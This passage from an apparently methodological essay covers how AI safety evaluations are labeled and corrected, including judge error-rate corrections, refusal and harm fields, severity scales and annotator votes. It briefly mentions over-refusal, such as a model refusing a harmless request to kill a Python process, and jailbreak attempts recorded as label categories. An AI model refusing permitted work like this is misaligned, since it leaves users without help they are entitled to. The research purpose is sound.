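This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it when language models act as judges, and estimating the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labeled. The correction recovers the true rates exactly in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, where (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 both equal 0.50.

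However, each system needs its own error rates. Applying the first system's FPR and TPR to the second would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.60. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a calibration set in this way can reverse the apparent order of two models. The models in that study answered exam questions, and on biology questions one judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. A difference as small as 0.09 makes the correction very unstable, because the formula divides by it.

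The calibration sample should also resemble the data used to measure the rate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw both samples by the same method, since error rates from examples chosen for convenience may not apply to what users see. They normally publish the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

A simpler correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this method, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate. The product is TPR × α, so it removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. The researchers couldn't estimate how many it missed because people had labeled only responses that the first judge flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that even a reported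 rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people independently check some of the responses.

Composite human labels are enough to correct a composite rate if researchers calibrate the judge separately for each system. In the invented example, they would find a TPR of 85% for system A and 45% for system B, and both corrected rates would be 10%. If they calibrated only on system A, they would correct system B's rate to 4.5% / 0.85, or 5.3%. Even the correct rates of 10% wouldn't show that most of system B's harmful responses are dangerous.

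Finding that out requires component labels, which record each harm separately. If the judge labels responses only as "harmful", then even when researchers know that it detects 90% of offensive and 40% of dangerous responses, System A's 8.5% could come from 9.4% offensive responses and no dangerous ones, or from 21.3% dangerous responses and no offensive ones. If annotators record which harm each flagged response contains, and find that 8.1% of all responses were flagged and offensive and 0.4% were flagged and dangerous, researchers can correct each rate separately. Dividing 8.1 by 0.9 gives 9% offensive, and dividing 0.4 by 0.4 gives 1% dangerous. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends reporting a judge's false accepts and false rejects for each line of a checklist, so that developers can see which lines to rewrite.

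Estimating a judge's detection rate takes a lot of work even with component labels. A random sample of 1,000 responses from system A would contain only about ten dangerous ones, and a detection rate of 40% estimated from ten cases has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Researchers would need to search deliberately for dangerous responses, without relying on the judge they are testing, and account for that search in their estimates.

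These corrections also assume the human labels are correct, so they can't recover objections that a majority vote discarded or ambivalence that annotators couldn't express in a forced choice.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a published comparison without detailed records of the experiment. They ran new experiments for their paper because the existing logs weren't enough. With a record of every attempt, others could recalculate a success rate for one try instead of 392, and with the saved responses they could add component labels later, but they can't do either with only the final yes-or-no labels.

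## Label designs for safety evaluation

Dataset builders can avoid many of these losses by recording several things about each exchange and leaving the final yes-or-no decision to whoever uses the data. The main designs repair different losses:

| Design | What it records | Loss it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt, response and refusal labels | What the user asked for, what the model wrote, and whether it declined | Merging parts of the exchange | New response and refusal labels for every model |
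| Harm categories under one verdict | Which kinds of harm are present | Merging harms | Few examples of rare harms |
| Intent and content labels for each category | Whether someone sought harm and whether harmful material appeared | Merging harms and parts of the exchange | Long definitions and two decisions per category |
| Severity levels | How bad the harm is | Treating mild and grave harm alike | Confusion between neighboring levels |
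| Individual votes | Each annotator's answer | Majority vote | More annotators per item and risks to their privacy |

### Labels for the prompt, the response and the refusal

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the WildGuard filter and its dataset, WildGuardMix. For each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the test set, three annotators judged whether the user's request was harmful, whether the response refused it, and whether the response was harmful.

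Refusal needs its own label because a harmless response can be either a refusal or an answer. A model asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) might give instructions, or it might refuse on the grounds that it can't help with violence. Both responses are harmless, but only the instructions are useful. Rao and colleagues tested whether a harm label could stand in for a refusal label by treating every "safe" verdict from an older filter, Llama-Guard2, as a refusal. The filter had an F1 score of 90.8 out of 100 for finding harmful responses but only 64.1 for finding refusals. WildGuard, which they trained on separate labels, scored 94.7 for harmful responses and 92.8 for refusals.

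Under the guidelines, a response also counts as a refusal if it declines one part of a request, but not if it gives warnings and then complies. The chatbot in the role-play about poisonous gas therefore counts as refusing, because it declined to give the procedure even though it offered to write the scene.

Annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. A single overall figure would not have shown that agreement was lowest for response harm. Rao and colleagues still reduced each of the three questions to a majority vote, so their design separates the parts of an exchange but does not preserve annotators' disagreements.

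They also told annotators to ignore the user's message when judging whether the response was harmful. This keeps the labels separate, but it can hide harm that depends on context. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who writes "You're too pretty to be gay" and an AI system that replies "Thank you!" The reply is innocuous by itself but accepts the stereotype. FairPrism's annotators rated the user's text and the AI's text separately, and also recorded whether the AI agreed with, disagreed with or ignored any harm in the user's text, so the response had its own label but was still read in context.

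### Harm categories under one verdict

In the *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators check each question and answer together against 14 categories, which range from hate speech to animal abuse. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. This is the "any" rule, but the dataset also keeps the label for each category, so a bank testing its chatbot could count only financial crime and privacy violations.

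The larger release covers 99,734 distinct pairs, with an average of 3.34 judgments each. Annotators agreed on the overall verdict 81.68% of the time. If that is an average over pairs of annotators, Cohen's kappa is about 0.63, since 55.36% of the verdicts were "unsafe". Two annotators count as agreeing even if they chose "unsafe" because of different harms, so agreement on the categories could be much lower.

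The categories overlap but aren't interchangeable. Hate speech and discrimination had a correlation of 0.408, so either one accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. Several categories each make up less than 6% of the unsafe pairs, so researchers have less data to train or test detectors for them. The categories also don't record whether the harm came from the user or the model.

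FairPrism provides evidence that separate categories can reveal differences between detectors. Fleisig and colleagues compared three hate speech classifiers with similar F1 scores (0.58, 0.60 and 0.59). On text that contained stereotypes but nothing demeaning, their accuracy was 64%, 25% and 22%. On demeaning text without stereotypes, it was 46%, 52% and 47%.

### Intent and content under a detailed definition

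Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give each harm category two binary labels. The intent label is positive if someone tries to cause or obtain harm, and the content label is positive if harmful material appears. Both apply to the whole conversation, because harm can build up over several turns. For harassment, the four combinations might look like this:

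| | No harassing content | Harassing content |
|---|---|---|
| No intent to harass | An ordinary conversation, or a safe discussion of harassment | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse from it |
| Intent to harass | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the model refuses | The model writes the message |

A company with a public chatbot might act only on content, while a security team might investigate repeated intent even when the model always refuses.

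Other research suggests that recording intent can improve a filter. Ferrao and colleagues trained one version of a Llama model to give only a harm label and another to describe the user's intent first. On two sets of prompts from outside the training data, the first version had an average F1 score of 0.668 and the second had 0.750.

Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco, mainly wanted to make labels consistent. They studied harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime, and for each they wrote what they call a "constitution", a long definition with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behavior such as a threat or sustained abuse.

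In this form of prescriptive annotation, language models replace the human annotators. A model reads the entire constitution each time it labels a conversation. To improve the constitution, the researchers run models from different companies and look for disagreements between their labels. An AI tool traces each disagreement to a passage and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

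For the main test, six models labeled 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They did so once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the constitution. Berlin and Swanda compared five of the models with the sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, and weighted the results to resemble ordinary traffic. These are some of their figures for disagreements with Opus per 1,000 conversations:

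| Model and label | Paragraph | Constitution | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, harassment intent | 22.9 | 0.4 | 57-fold |
| GPT-5.4, harassment content | 47.2 | 1.5 | 31-fold |
| GPT-5.4, nonviolent crime content | 8.1 | 1.5 | 5.4-fold |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, nonviolent crime intent | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hate speech content | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5-fold |

Disagreement fell in all 30 comparisons. The 57-fold reduction that the researchers emphasize is the largest, and the median is about 5.4-fold.

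The weighting helps to explain the 57-fold figure. For each category, the sample contained 200 conversations that an automated system had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that it had not. Berlin and Swanda put the share of harassment in real traffic at 0.88%. Each disagreement about a flagged conversation therefore adds 0.0088 / 200, or 0.044 per 1,000, while each disagreement about an unflagged one adds 0.9912 / 1,000, or about 1 per 1,000. A total of 0.4 per 1,000 means that the two models agreed on every unflagged conversation and disagreed on about nine flagged ones.

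Nine disagreements is a lot, because the constitution produced as few as 16 positive labels for harassment. If one model marked 16 conversations and the other 17, nine disagreements would mean they agreed on only 12 positives. The long definition apparently eliminated disagreement about ordinary conversations, which is useful for a filter because customers will turn it off if it raises too many false alarms. But it may have left considerable disagreement about the conversations most likely to contain harassment.

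Part of the reduction in disagreement comes from narrowing the category. The harassment constitution excludes hostility toward the AI and fiction without a real target, which can both count under the paragraph definition. Models have fewer opportunities to disagree when fewer conversations qualify, and they would agree perfectly under a definition that excluded everything.

Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people who had read the same constitutions, using 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Three models were unanimous about intent more often than three people in every category, but for harassment and hate speech the difference was only a few conversations. For nonviolent crime, the people disagreed on 118 conversations and the models on 33. About 100 of the conversations resembled a request to download a copyrighted movie for free. The constitution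 classifies this as a crime, but three of the study's four annotators did not. This one rule could therefore have caused most of the disagreement among the people.

The annotators also sometimes filed a conversation under one category and left related categories blank. A form that requires a separate answer for every category might prevent this mistake without replacing the annotators.

### Agreement between models and the choice of definition

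Agreement among models that read the same document is mainly evidence of reliability, because the models are similar methods in Campbell and Fiske's terms. Using three companies' models makes it less likely that one company's training explains the result, but the models may still share tendencies because they learned from much of the same text.

Labels can be consistent but wrong, as the harassment constitution shows. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 65% of the harassment, or 26 conversations, 17 of which asked for fabricated defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several revisions, the constitution still missed 48%. Models could have applied the original exclusion unanimously, so the researchers needed the human labels to detect the problem.

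Reviewing only the cases where models disagree can also miss gaps in the rules. One HarmBench request asked for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was greatly exaggerated. The hate speech constitution had no rule about genocide denial. If every model had answered "not hate speech", this kind of review would not have revealed the omission.

Berlin and Swanda offer some evidence of validity. For nonviolent crime, labels based on the constitution matched human labels better than labels based on any shorter definition did. But the human labelers had read the constitution too, so the comparison mostly shows that the models applied it similarly to the way they did. An independent check would need labels from people who had not read the constitution, such as users or specialists in the harm.

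The definition reflects the judgment of the company's staff. They merged a public description, the review team's earlier rulings and an existing prompt, debated the contradictions, and decided which later changes to accept. When annotators did not treat movie piracy as a crime, Berlin and Swanda counted this as a failure to follow the document. That is reasonable for enforcing the company's policy, but it provides no evidence that the policy matches what other people consider harmful.

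The choice of definition can matter more than the choice of model. When GPT-5.4 labeled nonviolent crime in HarmBench under different definitions, the labels from two definitions differed on as many as 587 of every 1,000 conversations. Berlin and Swanda do not publish their constitutions because the documents contain examples that people could misuse. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from reading the policy and raising objections to it.

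### Severity and levels of risk

Intent and content labels still don't distinguish a mild insult from a credible death threat. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators rate prompts and responses separately as safe, low, medium or high in four harm categories. Of 1,250 responses, 141 (11.3%) contained some harm, with 95 rated low and only 7 rated high. The binary harm rate would still be 11.3% if all 141 were rated high.

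The levels also let the researchers compare the severity of each response with that of its prompt. Responses were less severe in 61% of exchanges and more severe in 3.2%, or 40 exchanges. Separate binary labels for prompts and responses would have identified the 32 exchanges in which a safe prompt led to a harmful response, but missed the eight in which a harmful prompt led to a more harmful response. Because annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level, these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

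Severity can itself have several components. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of harm to people with disabilities, asked annotators to rate how urgently someone must respond, how serious the legal consequences are, and how much the person harmed would suffer. Telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is cooked could injure them without any legal consequence, while advice that denies someone the right to vote may have legal consequences without putting them in physical danger.

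Annotators find severity difficult to rate. DisaBench used four annotators with personal experience of disability. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 on the type of disability a prompt concerned and 0.63 on how harmful the prompt was, but only 0.43 to 0.56 on the three kinds of severity.

When Ferrao and colleagues' annotators disagreed, they usually differed by only one step on a four-point scale. But one step can change the binary label, because the cutoff falls between "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful."

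A scale with more levels isn't necessarily more precise. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.5 million labels for images, requests about images, and responses, all on a five-level scale. For requests and responses, the levels come from three automated safety filters rather than from ratings of severity. One filter has three possible outputs and the others have two each, which gives 12 combinations. The paper groups these into five levels, from "safe core", where all the filters classify the item as safe, to "unsafe core", where all classify it as unsafe.

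A level on this scale therefore records how far the filters agree that an interaction is harmful. A mild insult that all three flag ranks above a disguised weapon request that one of them misses.

To check the order of the levels, annotators compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called a tie:

| Levels of the two items | Tie | Same order as the dataset | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
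| One level apart | 22.4% | 61.8% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 14.0% | 80.2% | 5.8% |

Annotators judged items at the same level equally risky in 67.6% of pairs. In nearly two-fifths of pairs one level apart, they did not see the difference that the labels implied. They rarely reversed the order of items two or more levels apart. The scale is therefore useful for a rough ranking, but a one-level difference is weak evidence that two particular items differ in risk.

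In a separate check, annotators assigned levels to 600 items themselves. Their most common choice for each item matched the dataset's level 52.5% of the time and was within one level 83.8% of the time. Despite this imprecision, the researchers' own filters performed better when trained on five levels than on binary labels.

Collapsing a scale usually increases agreement. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in Indian languages, compared human ratings from 1 to 5 with a model judge's. Agreement was higher after the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or unsafe. Cohen's kappa was then between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Some increase is expected because a disagreement between 4 and 5 disappears once both count as unsafe. Builders can keep the original ratings and collapse them later.

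### Keeping individual votes

Builders can publish each annotator's answer alongside any of these fields. FairPrism includes three people's answers for each example and lets users choose the cutoff. Fleisig and colleagues suggest flagging text if one person finds harm in it, or requiring two to catch only severe harm. Users can also compute soft labels from these votes, and they can study how individuals answer if the builders identify annotators by a code. Oesterling and colleagues could look for misread instructions in DICES only because its builders had released the individual votes.

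DisaBench shows how much a measured harm rate can depend on the rule for combining votes. Two annotators judged each of 525 responses. Both found harm in 67, and they split on 143. The harm rate is 12.8% if a response needs both votes to count as harmful and 40% if it needs only one. Kim and colleagues had a fifth person decide the split cases and reported 23.6%.

The individual annotations are not planned for release, to protect the annotators' privacy. There are only four annotators, and their disabilities may affect their answers, so readers might be able to identify someone from a pattern of votes. Publishing only the number of votes for each answer would reduce that risk and still let users change the cutoff, but researchers could not follow one person's judgments across items.

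### One record and three decisions

A record can combine several of these designs. The role-play exchange about poisonous gas, a polite jailbreak attempt that the chatbot refused, would get "harmful = 1" under a composite label that covers offensive content and jailbreak attempts. Suppose that five annotators fill in separate fields instead:

| Field | Answers |
|---|---|
| Offensive wording | 0 of 5 say yes |
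| Evasion attempt (a technique for getting past the model's rules) | 4 of 5 say yes |
| Harm sought | 3 of 5 choose "dangerous substances", 2 choose "none" |
| Response harm | 0 of 5 say yes |
| Refusal | 5 of 5 say yes |
| Severity if the model had complied | 4 choose "high", 1 chooses "medium" |

People with different purposes can now derive different binary labels from the same record:

| Decision | Rule | Result |
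|---|---|---|
| Should a security team study the prompt? | At least two annotators see an evasion attempt | Yes |
| Did the attack succeed? | Most annotators see response harm | No |
| Should a writing tool for crime novelists block the prompt? | At least 70% see harm sought, and most choose "high" severity | No, because only 60% see harm sought |

The composite label would be "yes" each time, which is wrong for the second and third decisions. A homework helper for children could use the third rule with a cutoff of 30% and block the prompt. Both filters could use only the first three fields and the severity rating, because they run before a response exists.

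A researcher studying excessive refusals could also use the record. Two of the five annotators thought the user wanted nothing harmful, so the chatbot may have been too cautious with a novelist.

### Testing a design

Extra fields are useful only if annotators can tell them apart and somebody needs the answers. Builders can test a design in six steps.

1. State the use. "Measuring safety" is too vague, but "estimating how often this model gives usable instructions for a weapon" tells the builders that they need a response label and a category. They can drop any field that no planned decision requires.

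2. Define each field. The definition should specify which text the annotator judges, what counts, and whether the annotator applies a rule or gives a personal opinion. It should also explain what to do when two answers seem reasonable, for example by allowing a response set.

3. Run a pilot. Ferrao and colleagues had all six of their annotators label the same 30 prompts before they finalized the guidelines. A random pilot of that size would probably contain no polite jailbreak attempts, so builders should add unusual combinations deliberately. Amironesei, in *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, describes how a US government evaluation program follows annotator training and labeling with feedback from the annotators and a second review, and documents changes throughout.

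4. Check that the fields separate. Two annotators' answers about evasion should correlate more strongly with each other than one annotator's answers about evasion correlate with the other's answers about offensive wording. If the first correlation is 0.70 and the second is 0.65, the annotators are barely distinguishing the two fields. The builders should then rewrite the definitions or merge the fields.

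5. Check agreement on each field. High agreement about refusal can't make up for low agreement about response harm. For rare harms, the builders should publish the full table of counts as well as kappa.

6. Apply the decision rule last. The builders or users choose a cutoff that reflects the costs of the two possible mistakes, test it on items they did not use to choose it, and keep the original fields so that others can apply a different rule.

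The fourth step depends on the sample as well as the annotators. If every jailbreak attempt in the pilot is also abusive, evasion and offensive wording will look the same even to annotators who understand the difference, so the pilot needs examples of all four combinations of the two fields.

### What extra fields cost

Even a small addition to a labeling form is expensive in a large dataset. If another field takes 30 seconds to fill in and three annotators label each of 10,000 exchanges, it adds 250 hours of work. At the average of $17.78 an hour that Rao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $4,400.

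Builders can save time by asking follow-up questions only when they are relevant. ARIA's annotators begin by judging whether the AI system violated a guardrail (a rule about what it must not do). If a form asked about severity only after a "yes", annotators would skip the question for most harmless exchanges. But after a mistaken "no", builders would also lose the follow-up answers, so they should have someone complete the full form for a random sample of exchanges marked "no".

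Adding fields can also make annotators spend longer with disturbing text. Kim and colleagues limited sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators pass distressing categories to someone else. Asking another question of someone who has already read an exchange probably does less harm than showing the exchange to another person. This is a reason to prefer extra fields to extra votes when the budget allows only one.

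Rare harms limit how finely builders can divide the data. If 0.88% of conversations contain harassment, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 88 cases. Dividing them evenly among four severity levels would leave 22 at each, too few to estimate a filter's recall precisely.

When annotators agree less on individual fields than on the composite label, the individual labels are less reliable, but they also reveal disagreement that the composite label obscures. For example, two annotators may agree that a reply is unsafe but disagree about whether it is hateful or discriminatory. This disagreement is a reason to improve the definitions if anyone who uses the data has to treat the two harms differently.

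### When a single binary label is better

A single label is usually better for a simple factual question, or for a filter with one settled policy and one possible action if the label is declared to be a formative index.

Binary labels are also useful for screening. An operator with a million conversations can't ask people to fill in six fields for each, but it can use a quick yes-or-no judgment to pick a few thousand for full annotation and add a random sample of the rest.

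A team that monitors one chatbot from week to week can rely on a single label. If the rate of exchanges labeled harmful jumps, the team can add fields to a sample of recent exchanges to find out which harm has increased.
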